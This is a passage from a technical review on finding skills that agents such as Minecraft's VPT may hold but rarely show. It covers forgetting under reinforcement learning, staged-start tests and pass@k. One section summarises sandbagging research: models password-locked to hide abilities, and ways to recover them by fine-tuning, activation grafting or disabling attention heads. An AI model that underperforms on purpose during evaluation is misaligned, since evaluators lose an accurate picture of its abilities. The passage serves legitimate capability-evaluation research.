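| KL(π_pretrained, π), as in VPT | 0.84% | 0.13% | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| KL(π, π_pretrained) | 0.035% | practically 0 | 4.8% | 3.5% |

The effect depends on the size of the reward gap relative to the weight. For pillar jumping, the gap shrinks as the next reward gets further away. These percentages suggest that the habit is more likely to have survived where other actions would have earned little more reward. They don't predict how often the diamond agent pillar jumps, because a pillar takes many separate actions, with a penalty on each.

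### The diamond agent on other tasks

*GROOT* provides the best available comparison of VPT before and after RL, and reports that the RL-trained agent "lost the capability of most tasks outside diamond mining path". The evidence comes from a benchmark of 30 short Minecraft tasks, such as hunting animals, sleeping in a bed and building a snow golem. Each agent produced ten 30-second videos of each task. People then made 1,500 comparisons between pairs of videos, each time choosing the one in which the agent did the task better.

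*GROOT* turns these choices into TrueSkill ratings, a system for ranking video-game players in which everyone starts at 25:

| VPT version | Rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 20.7 | 0.8 |
| Early-game model | 22.2 | 0.8 |
| After RL | 19.2 | 0.9 |

RL started from the early-game model, so the relevant drop is from 22.2 to 19.2. This drop is about two and a half times the combined uncertainty, so it is probably real. The gap between the pre-trained model and the RL-trained one is much less certain. Human players scored 34.2, so all three models did poorly.

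The ratings don't show that the agent lost the capability, though. None of the VPT versions can take instructions, so a rating reflects what the agent did in the first 30 seconds. An agent that always starts by looking for a tree will fail to hunt a cow whether or not it still knows how. *GROOT* partly attributes the early-game model's higher rating to its habit of exploring, which helps in the exploration tasks.

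The benchmark includes a pillar-building task, where the agent starts out holding a stack of dirt, and a shield task, where it starts with a shield and faces three zombies. *GROOT* doesn't give separate results for the RL-trained agent on either task. Baker and colleagues don't report how often their agent pillar jumped before and after RL, so neither paper shows what happened to pillar jumping.

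### Skills that decay out of sight

Researchers have measured forgetting more directly in other games. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) divide a task into situations close to the start, which the agent meets constantly, and those far from it, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones. A pre-trained agent may be good at the far part, but practice on the close part may ruin the skills it needs before it gets there.

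In one experiment, researchers pre-trained an agent on the later rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old platform game, and then used RL to teach it the whole game from the first room. At intervals they placed the agent in Room 7, the first room it had practised in, and recorded how often it succeeded. Its success rate fell considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, once the agent could reach Room 7 on its own, but never returned to its original level.

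A simulated robot arm lost its skills even faster. The arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, remove a bolt and push another object around a wall, and its pre-trained policy could do only the last two. After 100,000 steps of RL on the whole sequence, its success at pushing the object around the wall had fallen to zero. The policy still gave high probability to some of the right actions, but this wasn't enough to complete the task. The arm later relearned the task in a different way, so the training had not simply uncovered the old skill.

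Wołczyk and colleagues tried several remedies. Two of them use the same KL divergence as VPT, with the pre-trained policy first, but measure it in different places:

- **Kickstarting** compares the two policies in the situations that the agent meets during RL.
- **Rehearsal** compares them in situations saved from pre-training, whether or not the agent still meets them. (Wołczyk and colleagues call this behavioural cloning, because the agent keeps imitating its old self.)

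Kickstarting and rehearsal both helped in *NetHack*, a dungeon game in which the pre-trained agent had imitated a rule-based program and rarely left the first level. RL without either method made the agent worse. With kickstarting, its score rose from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points, and rehearsal produced the second-best score. But rehearsal was better at preserving the agent's skill at Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle found deeper in the dungeon, because it kept the puzzle in the training data. Kickstarting preserved this skill poorly because the agent didn't reach the puzzle early in training, so its moves there couldn't be compared with the pre-trained agent's.

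On the robot task, the success rate on the full sequence reached 80% with rehearsal, while kickstarting failed completely. Kickstarting penalises the agent for departing from the pre-trained policy, which had never learned the first two steps, so the penalty held the agent to bad behaviour on those steps.

VPT's penalty seems to be of the kickstarting kind, since Baker and colleagues describe no store of old play for the agent to rehearse. If so, it acts directly on pillar jumping, because the agent constantly meets situations where it could build a pillar. It protects shield use much less. Keeping the policy steady around trees and caves may limit how far the shared weights drift, but the penalty doesn't directly constrain what the agent would do with a shield in its hand. It also gives little protection to walling off zombies if the agent met few of them during ten-minute episodes.

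Another way to limit drift is to freeze most of the network. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft by practising inside a learned simulation of the game. They first trained a policy to imitate recorded players. During RL, they froze the large network that interprets the game and updated only the small parts that choose actions and predict reward. They also penalized the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of the imitating policy, using KL(π, π_prior), with the arguments in the opposite order to VPT's.

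Freezing the large network protects what the agent has learned about how the game works, but the part that chooses actions can still lose a habit. The weight on Dreamer 4's penalty is 0.3, which is larger than VPT's, but the two weights aren't comparable because Dreamer 4's training uses only the sign of each advantage (whether an action did better or worse than expected), not its size. The percentages in the one-step example therefore don't apply to Dreamer 4.

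### Why RL often appears to forget little

Since 2025, several studies of language and robot models have reported that RL causes very little forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can, then tested both on unrelated tasks. RL left the old abilities almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but substantially weakened the old abilities.

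Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training examples come from. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts, so training shifts probability among answers it was already fairly likely to give. Supervised training can pull it towards answers it would almost never have given. To check this, they trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and the results were much like those of ordinary RL. In a small image-recognition task, they worked out which correct labels would change the model least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL.

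They found that the KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting well, explaining 96% of the variation in the image task and 71% in the language models. They also proved that, in a simplified case where every answer is either right or wrong, RL ends up at the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed.

The closest successful policy may still drop an unrewarded skill. If the network can represent any policy, the closest successful one is the old policy with the failures removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. In the one-step example, that policy never uses the skill. The theorem describes which successful behaviour RL tends towards, and it does not imply that behaviour that forfeits the reward will survive.

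Results from 2026 are mixed. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained large robot models with RL on one task after another and found little forgetting, unlike most earlier work on learning tasks in sequence. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that RL preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter language model's internal circuits than supervised training did, though the model learned the new task more slowly with RL. But the paper also found that the divergence between the models' outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting.

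Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier studies understated forgetting because they used a narrow range of tasks or old datasets that the models may have seen in pre-training. They trained models in sequence on five recent sets of image-based problems, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. Ordinary RL made the models worse at earlier tasks. The usual KL penalty didn't prevent this, and it made new tasks harder to learn.

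Luo and colleagues trace the failure to where the penalty applies, much as Wołczyk and colleagues did for kickstarting. The penalty compares the policies on the current task, but forgetting is a change in behaviour on earlier ones. They prove that

loss on the old task ≤ B √(H·D/2),

where *B* is the range of possible rewards, *H* is the maximum number of steps and *D* is the average divergence per step, KL(π_old, π), measured on the *old* task. The bound is a guarantee rather than a forecast, and it is a weak one for long tasks. For a Minecraft episode of 12,000 actions, guaranteeing a loss below 10% of the range would require *D* to be under about two millionths. This doesn't refute the correlation that Shenfeld and colleagues found, because divergence on the new task can still be a good guide when old and new tasks are similar. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic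 Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, still regard it as an open problem whether RL can overcome forgetting on harder sequences of visual tasks.

Even the more optimistic findings are consistent with what happened to VPT. Shenfeld and colleagues compared RL with supervised training, while Baker and colleagues compared RL with and without a penalty. An agent trained with RL can forget less than one trained with supervised learning and still forget too much to make a pickaxe. RL also changed VPT a lot, taking it from making crafting tables to making iron pickaxes and beyond. If forgetting grows with the distance a policy moves, this change should cause more forgetting than a modest improvement at mathematics.

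The order of the rewards matters too. A language model learning to answer mathematics questions can earn a reward on its first attempt. VPT, by contrast, had to keep its rare skill with later tools through a long period of practice with wood, and losing that skill meant it could earn none of the later rewards. A study that tests old abilities only at the end of training on short questions would miss this kind of failure.

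A language model's prompt usually indicates the task, so training can change how the model answers mathematics questions without changing how it writes stories. VPT has no prompt to separate tasks in this way, so rewarding it for chopping trees directly lowers the probability of pillar jumping.

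## Detecting a skill by staged starts and fine-tuning

The simplest way to check for a skill is to let the agent play many times and count how often the skill appears. If it never appears, the tester can still put an upper limit on how common it is. Suppose the agent shows the skill in a fraction *p* of its runs. The chance that *n* independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

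(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when *n* is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small.

A skill that never appeared in the 2,500 zero-shot runs by Baker and colleagues could still have a true rate of 0.12%, or one run in about 830. RL can work with a rate that low. If the pre-trained model smelted no iron in any of those hour-long runs, and smelting was equally likely at any time in the hour, it could still smelt iron in one ten-minute episode out of 5,000. That is about 280 of the 1.4 million episodes in the main RL run.

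The limit also holds only if someone would have noticed the skill. Minecraft counts the items a player crafts, but not barriers built or gaps crossed. To count those, someone has to watch the recordings or write a program to search the logs. Baker and colleagues don't report such a search, so there is no count for barriers or parkour, not even zero, to put into the formula.

Even a careful count depends on both how often the situation arises and how often the agent then uses the skill. If one run in 100 contains a suitable gap, 2,500 runs give the agent about 25 chances to jump. Seeing no jumps in those 25 chances shows only that the agent jumps less than about 12% of the gaps it meets. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 chances, or 30,000 hour-long runs. A tester who started the agent in front of a gap would need only 300 runs of perhaps a minute each.

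Small samples can also make a rare behaviour look common. For *Interpretability in Action*, researchers gave the RL-trained agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start of an episode. On the first try, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to look for trees. When the researchers tried to film this, they needed over 500 more episodes to see it again. In most of the other episodes, the agent used the logs and carried on with its task.

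### Putting the agent where the skill is useful

A staged start begins the test in a situation where the skill is possible and useful. The same researchers used one to test for a fault, because they suspected that the agent would mistake a villager in brown clothes for a tree trunk. In ordinary villages it sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but they ran off and it stopped attacking. When the researchers penned a villager in with invisible blocks and put leaves and logs overhead, the agent punched the villager to death in about 30% of episodes.

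The same method would work for pillar jumping, shielding and parkour. These designs are suggestions, and nobody seems to have published results for VPT on exactly these tests:

| Skill | Starting inventory | Terrain and threat | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar jumping | A stack of dirt, in hand | A pit four blocks deep with unbreakable walls and floor; no threat | The agent gets out on a column it placed | The agent's own actions, replayed in shuffled order |
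| Shielding, with a shield | A shield, in hand; no armour | Open ground at night; one zombie in view | The shield blocks at least half the zombie's blows | The same scene without the zombie |
| Shielding, with a barrier | A stack of dirt, in hand | A dead-end tunnel one block wide; a zombie approaching from the open end | Blocks close the tunnel before the zombie arrives and are still there 20 seconds later | The same tunnel without the zombie |
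| Parkour | Nothing | Stone platforms over a drop, three blocks apart; a tree on the last one | The agent crosses three gaps in a row | A script that holds "forward", "sprint" and "jump" throughout |

Each test also needs an untrained control, a network of the same design with random weights, to show how often an agent would pass by accident. The comparisons in the last column are harder to beat. For instance, the pre-trained model often presses "use" for other reasons, so holding up a shield is weak evidence of shielding unless the model does it more when a zombie is there. A script that jumps constantly will clear some gaps by luck, so the parkour test requires clearing three in a row.

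The starting situation should make the skill useful without doing part of it for the agent. Giving the agent a shield is reasonable, because the test is whether it can use one. But starting it mid-sprint at the edge of a gap would remove most of the timing that the test is meant to measure.

The scene should also remove difficulties unrelated to the skill. *GROOT* reports that its agent often failed to switch to the right item among those it carried, which is a reason to put the shield or dirt directly in the agent's hand. The threat should be in view, because the agents that Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained to hunt sheep (*MCU*, 2025) never learned to look around when the sheep appeared behind them.

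Another difficulty is that a staged start begins with VPT's memory empty. The RL-trained agent's memory holds about six seconds of play, and when researchers wiped it at every step, the agent could barely chop one log. Feeding the agent a few seconds of recorded play leading up to the scene would fill the memory and make the situation less strange.

### Two benchmarks that test single skills

The pillar and shield tasks in *GROOT*'s benchmark, Minecraft SkillForge, use staged starts of this kind. The pillar task takes place on a plain, and judges rank the videos on a scale that starts at running away, then rises to looking down, to jumping and placing dirt, and finally to building a very high pillar. In the shield task, the agent wears a full set of diamond armour and faces the zombies, and judges consider only whether it ignores them or uses the shield. In another task, the agent has to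 climb a mountain, but none of the 30 tasks tests parkour.

The pillar-jumping and shielding tasks make each skill possible but not very useful. An agent on an open plain has no reason to climb, and VPT can't take instructions. Diamond armour absorbs most of a zombie's blow, so the shield adds little protection. The published description doesn't specify the time of day, and zombies burn in sunlight. An agent that runs away for 30 seconds may therefore be making a sensible choice.

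*MCU*, short for Minecraft Universe, has far more tasks, with 3,452 basic ones. A language model, GPT-4o, writes the game commands that set up each scene, adds a few random items or creatures, and checks its own work. The commands are then run in the game, and GPT-4o revises them if they produce errors. For marking, GPT-4o first writes criteria for the task, then looks at one video frame in every 30 and gives a mark of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 on each of six aspects, such as progress and efficiency.

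Zheng and colleagues published separate pillar results for two versions of VPT. They averaged each agent's progress over 30 runs:

| Agent | Progress on building a pillar |
|---|---|
| VPT, early-game model | 0.00 |
| VPT, after RL | 0.10 |
| GROOT | 0.40 |
| STEVE-1 | 0.60 |

The early-game model must have scored zero in all 30 runs, because a single mark of 0.25 would have raised its average to 0.01. By the 3/n rule, it makes visible progress on a pillar in fewer than about 10% of such runs. The RL-trained agent's 0.10 could come from three perfect pillars or from twelve runs with the lowest partial mark. Partial marks seem more likely if the criteria resemble SkillForge's, because an agent that looks down to dig would earn some credit. The scores therefore don't show that RL improved pillar jumping. They also can't show that RL erased the skill, because the early-game model never displayed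 it on this test.

STEVE-1's score suggests that the early-game model's score of zero understates what its weights could support. STEVE-1 is that same model, trained further on recorded play to follow instructions. It may have learned something about pillars from those recordings, but it also had the advantage of being given an instruction for the task.

These numbers may not be fully reliable, because a few of the printed averages don't match the scores they summarize. For example, STEVE-1's five building scores average 0.22, but the table lists 0.13.

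The automatic marking is good at picking the better of two videos. Its average F1 score across the six aspects was 91.5 out of 100 when compared with experienced players' choices on 236 pairs (F1 combines the share of the marker's picks that were right with the share of the right answers it found). For progress alone the score was 84, and by type of task it ranged from 100 for survival and exploration to 62 for crafting, where small details on the screen matter. But Zheng and colleagues used only pairs with a clear winner. They left out ties and pairs in which the players thought both attempts were bad, and these will make up most pairs when an agent barely has a skill.

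For single videos, the automatic progress marks had a correlation of 0.78 with people's marks, compared with 0.83 between one person's marks and another's. This agreement is good enough to rank agents over many tasks, but less reassuring when a conclusion depends on a few runs of one task.

The marker can miss brief actions. It gets one frame in 30, or one every second and a half, and a jump lasts a little over half a second, so a given jump would appear in those frames less than half the time. The marker could also easily miss a shield that the agent raised for a moment. A pillar is easier to mark because it stays standing. For shields and parkour, a program that reads the agent's position and health from the game would be more reliable.

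Testing in a single scene can also mislead, no matter who scores the runs. The GROOT agent scored 0.85 at sleeping in a bed with the bed in front of it on an empty plain. Inside a house, its score fell to 0.50 because it sometimes opened a chest or walked out. Its score against skeletons fell from 0.56 to 0.30 in a harder version of the task. Each score is an average of only ten runs, but drops this large are a good reason to test VPT on several pits, tunnels and gaps.

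### Brief fine-tuning as a probe

A staged start won't reveal a skill that the agent seldom uses even in the right situation. In that case, the tester can train the agent briefly on examples and see how quickly the skill appears.

Baker and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the house-building recordings, in which contractors had ten minutes to finish a basic house. The training took about six hours on 16 graphics processors, less than a thousandth of the processor time they had spent on pre-training, though on faster chips. The model then collected 7 times as many logs and made 59 times as many planks and 213 times as many crafting tables. It also placed a table, opened it and made wooden tools, then dug up cobblestone and made stone tools, all of which it had never done in ordinary runs. A proficient player needs about 2,790 actions to get that far.

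The 213-fold increase for crafting tables is oddly high. Applied to the pre-trained model's rate of 0.19 per hour, it gives about 40 per hour, or one every minute and a half, compared with the contractors' 5.44 per hour in general play. Baker and colleagues don't comment on this, and they may have calculated the ratio from a different baseline. If the figure is right, the model learned to make tables far more often than anyone needs them, so a large increase in a behaviour doesn't necessarily show skill in using it.

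Baker and colleagues also saved copies of the model during pre-training and fine-tuned each one on the house-building recordings. The results showed that the model was still learning after its play in ordinary runs had levelled off. Another common measure, the model's error in predicting contractors' actions, would have been misleading, because it began to rise after 7 of the 30 passes through the data even though the model wasn't getting worse at playing.

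The same training reversed the ranking of the three model sizes, from smallest first to largest first. Baker and colleagues thought the larger models had ranked lower at first because they had adapted too closely to the look of web videos, and they checked this on contractor recordings from outside the house-building set. After only a few steps of fine-tuning, all three models predicted these recordings much better, and the largest did best. So few steps could hardly have taught a model much about Minecraft, and it probably knew more than its play had shown. The comparison between sizes isn't entirely fair, though, because the largest model had gone through the web videos 30 times and the others 15 times.

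### Telling elicitation from teaching

The recordings may have taught the house-building model to make stone tools, or they may have drawn out a skill that it had already learned from web videos. Three kinds of control help to separate these possibilities, though VPT's results don't show which is correct.

**Training from scratch** gives the same examples to a network with random weights. Baker and colleagues report that the pre-trained model did much better. They also varied the amount of pre-training, from one hour of play to the full 70,000 hours. Only models with more than 5,000 hours made crafting tables in ordinary runs. After house-building training, only the model with the full 70,000 hours made stone tools, so the house-building recordings alone were not enough. But that model also had 0.5 billion parameters, while the others in the comparison had 71 million, so either the extra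 data or the larger network could explain the stone tools.

Even a perfect comparison with an untrained network would not show that a pre-trained model already had the skill. A model that can recognize blocks, open menus and drag items may learn to make a stone pickaxe quickly without having learned it before. A better control would be a model pre-trained on the same videos with every instance of the skill cut out. It would have the same general knowledge of Minecraft but no experience of, for example, pillar jumping. If both models then learned to pillar jump equally fast, they would be learning it during fine-tuning.

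**Fine-tuning on few examples** limits how much the examples can teach. If a few examples produce a skill that would normally take thousands to learn, the agent must already have had most of it. This argument works poorly for short skills. One recording of a running jump shows nearly everything about that jump, including which keys to press, in what order and for how long, so an agent that copies it after one example may never have known how to jump a gap. The argument is stronger for long, varied skills such as making stone tools, which takes thousands of actions in changing surroundings, but the house-building recordings used for fine-tuning were not a small set.

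A **transfer** test uses cases that the examples didn't cover. A tester could demonstrate a three-block pillar of dirt on a plain, then see whether the agent builds a ten-block pillar of cobblestone to leave a ravine. For parkour, the examples could show straight jumps and the test could require diagonal ones. For shields, the examples could show people blocking zombies and the test could require blocking a skeleton's arrows. Success on the new cases would suggest that the examples had brought out a broader ability than the one they showed.

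The new cases have to be new to the agent, because an agent that has practised in a handful of pits may have learned only how to escape from those pits. Zheng and colleagues showed how many examples an agent can memorize by using RL to train agents to hunt sheep from between 100 and 10 million different starting situations. With few situations, the agents did well in training and poorly elsewhere, and the gap closed only at around 10 million.

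### Skills that researchers hid on purpose

With VPT, nobody knows in advance which skills the model has. Language-model researchers avoid this problem by hiding a known skill and then trying to recover it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password. The model's performance with the password gave them a known target.

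For programming, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate the poor answers of one with 1 billion. They did much the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faults in programs. Fine-tuning on good answers then restored most of the hidden skill with surprisingly few examples. For tasks with long answers, one example was often enough, and 512 did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because each answer is a single letter, which carries little information.

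One worked program can't teach a model to program, so these results are clear cases of elicitation. Training on one recognizable group of problems also restored performance on others, and it could even unlock skills that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance rose above that model's level but stayed below the target, however many examples there were. The explanations of faults also fell short of the target, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate the reference explanations well. RL recovered most of the hidden skill when it started from mediocre examples and a program could recognize good answers, but those examples had to be good enough. This resembles VPT's trouble with smelting.

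Later work has tried methods that don't retrain the model. The main idea is to change its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it produces an answer. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), as Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarize it in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that fine-tuning brought out hidden skills but that adding a fixed quantity to the activations did not. Le, Tan and Williams-King instead set one component of the activations to a value taken from honest answers. They tested this on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured

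share recovered = (score after grafting − locked score) / (honest score − locked score).

The result was 94% to 101%, about as good as fine-tuning. Le and colleagues explain that the lock works like a gate. Accuracy stays low until the component passes a threshold close to its honest value, then recovers, so a small change in the right direction may appear to have no effect. A component they found using primary-school science questions also unlocked hazardous knowledge that a model was withholding. But models that underperformed because of a prompt, fine-tuning or RL each needed a different component, so a tester may have to know how a skill became hidden.

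These recovery rates may be high mainly because the locks are weak, not because the methods are good. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that skills in password-locked models are easy to recover, so success on them is weak evidence that a method would work on a harder case. Its own test models go through extra stages of training that make them resist both prompting and fine-tuning. A model that keeps failing may have lost the skill during that training, so the researchers have to show that the skill is still there before they can conclude that the elicitation method missed it.

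A password-locked model is a good analogy for an agent that would raise a shield if it ever held one. The password corresponds to the rare situation of holding a shield, which a staged start creates. The analogy is weaker for a skill that RL has weakened. Greenblatt and colleagues kept training their models to answer well with the password while locking them, so the hidden skill got constant practice. RL gave VPT no such practice at shielding. A few examples might therefore fully restore a locked skill but fail to restore one that VPT has partly forgotten.

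The cause of the poor performance also differs. Much of the recent work is about sandbagging, which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) defines as strategic underperformance during evaluation, as distinct from ordinary failure. That study disabled the attention heads (parts of the network that select which earlier information to use) whose connections changed most when the model was sandbagging. Performance rose, while answers under honest conditions stayed nearly as good. Nothing suggests that VPT underperforms on purpose, so if it fails to pillar jump, there may be no single mechanism to disable that would bring out the skill.

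### What looking inside VPT can add

Researchers can examine VPT's network without running whole episodes. For *Interpretability in Action*, they recorded 15 seconds of play and showed the same frames to the agent repeatedly. The agent's action probabilities were identical each time, which removes the randomness that makes ordinary runs so hard to compare. They then switched off each of 8,192 attention outputs in turn, at every frame, and measured the change in the probability of attacking. The change was noticeable only when that probability wasn't already close to 0 or 1.

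The same approach could test for a latent skill with little effort. A tester could show the agent a recording of a person pillar jumping and measure the probability it assigns to the person's next key at each frame. Comparing the models before and after RL would show whether training had lowered those probabilities, even if neither model ever built a pillar on its own.

High probabilities wouldn't prove that the agent can perform the skill, because the person in the recording corrects every small mistake, while an agent acting alone has to recover from its own. Wołczyk and colleagues' robot arm still gave high probability to some of the right actions after it had lost the ability to complete the task. Low probabilities would also be ambiguous, since the agent might press the keys in a slightly different rhythm. Switching off one output at a time can miss a skill that depends on many parts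 together. The researchers also studied only one trained agent, and they warn that training with a different random seed might produce an agent that behaves differently in unusual situations.

### What a failed test allows an evaluator to conclude

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a skill if it performs well on representative examples of the task, and possesses the skill if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well on them. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the skill itself. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. This definition makes it hard to prove that a model lacks a skill, because a prompt that nobody has tried might elicit it.

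The same problem arises with an agent that takes no prompts, because there may always be an untried pit, tunnel or zombie that would have brought the skill out. A failed test therefore supports a claim only about the conditions the evaluator tried. If VPT failed to leave 300 varied pits, the evaluator could say that it gets out of pits like those less than about 1% of the time. If it also failed after training on 50 recordings of pillar jumping, the evaluator could add that this much training wasn't enough to elicit the skill. Neither result would show that VPT had learned nothing about pillars from the videos.

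How far a failure should change the evaluator's mind depends on how often the tests would find a skill that was really there. Suppose the evaluator begins by thinking that the agent is as likely to have the skill as not, and that an agent without it never passes. If the tests find a real skill 90% of the time, failure lowers the chance that the agent has it to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

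If they find it only half the time, the chance is still one in three.

An evaluator can estimate that detection rate by deliberately hiding a skill. For VPT, the evaluator might train a copy to pillar jump only when a red square appears in the corner of the screen, then give it to a second team that doesn't know about the square. Failing to find a latent skill in the original agent is weak evidence that none exists if the team's tests also miss the hidden one, and stronger evidence if they find it. The estimated rate will probably be too high, though, for skills that have decayed from lack of practice.

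An evaluator testing for a dangerous skill also has to consider what other people could do with the model later. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a skill covers only what a user could get from prompts. It leaves out skills that light fine-tuning would bring out, which matter once a developer releases the weights, as OpenAI did with VPT. Greenblatt and colleagues' fine-tuning tests don't measure what a model could do with added tools, with software that lets it act in many steps, or after a much larger training run. An evaluator who has tested a model only without fine-tuning, or only with a few hours of it, can't rule out the skill under those other conditions.

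## Repeated sampling and the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds

A language model can attempt the same mathematics problem hundreds of times in a few minutes, and a program can check every answer. Researchers can therefore look for rare skills by letting the model try again and again. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

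pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that shows a skill in 1% of runs has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%. If it shows the skill in one run in 10,000, its pass@256 is only 2.5%.

In practice nobody knows *p*. The tester makes *n* attempts, counts the *c* that succeed, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts would contain a success:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

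C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only failures. With one success in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs include the success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting p = 1/4 into the first formula gives 44%. That shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, because overestimating *p* raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The counting formula is unbiased, but it works only for *k* up to *n*.

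On a benchmark, pass@k is an average over many problems. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. After ten attempts, the first still solves half the problems and the second solves nearly all. So pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, and pass@k at large *k* measures how many problems it can solve at all.

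### Right answers reached by luck

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picked one at random would be right once in 1,000 tries on average. With 1,024 tries per problem, it would get at least one correct answer on 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 64% of problems. On a multiple-choice test with four options, it would reach 94% after ten tries.

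Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME questions, so they had to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. They read the reasoning behind every correct answer to the problems that each model had solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model before RL had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer rested on sound reasoning. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally get right without reasoning, which left 18 of 30. The model had solved seven of these in under 5% of attempts, and Yue and colleagues judged the reasoning sound for five and ambiguous for one.

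These checks are convincing for GSM8K but weaker for the AIME. One of the two solutions that Yue and colleagues print as examples of correct reasoning reaches the right answer, 73, through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Its method is right, so the answer isn't a blind guess, but a strict marker would have rejected the solution. Programming tasks mostly avoid this problem because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

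### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens

Yue and colleagues studied RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Most of the models they studied were trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With eight answers per question, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one correct answer in only about 8% of groups.

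They compared models before and after RL. For mathematics, they tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on six benchmarks. They also tested two models trained for programming and one trained for mathematical problems with pictures. The RL-trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models (those before RL) overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128.

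The lists of solved problems are more informative than the curves. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Among about 50 consecutive programming problems, the RL-trained model failed four that the starting model could solve and solved one that the starting model could not.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves and measured it along the way. Omni-MATH is a set of competition problems and MATH500 an easier one:

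| Stage of training | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reliability nearly tripled on the harder set, while coverage fell by about 5 points. Nearly all the gain in reliability came in the first 150 steps. Adding a small KL penalty made coverage worse. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped slightly.

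Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, and that the base model's abilities limit what this training can achieve. As further evidence, they report that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, in which a model learns to copy a stronger model's reasoning, raised the whole pass@k curve, so the limit applies to the training method and not to the network.

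They write that base models "consistently surpass" the trained ones at large *k* on all benchmarks, which overstates some of their results. When they compared six RL methods, all six had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, and three did on the Omni-MATH test.

### How firm the crossover is

Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of *k* reuse the same attempts, so they rise and fall together, and two curves can easily cross by chance. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tests the whole curve at once and counts a crossover only if the RL-trained model is clearly ahead at some smaller *k* and clearly behind at some larger one. Yang applied the test to nine public RL-trained models, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on. Only one narrowly passed, and none did after a correction for the number of models tested. The crossovers could still be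 real, because the test can miss them. For one of the models, Yang calculates that it would have confirmed a crossover of the estimated size only 14% of the time.

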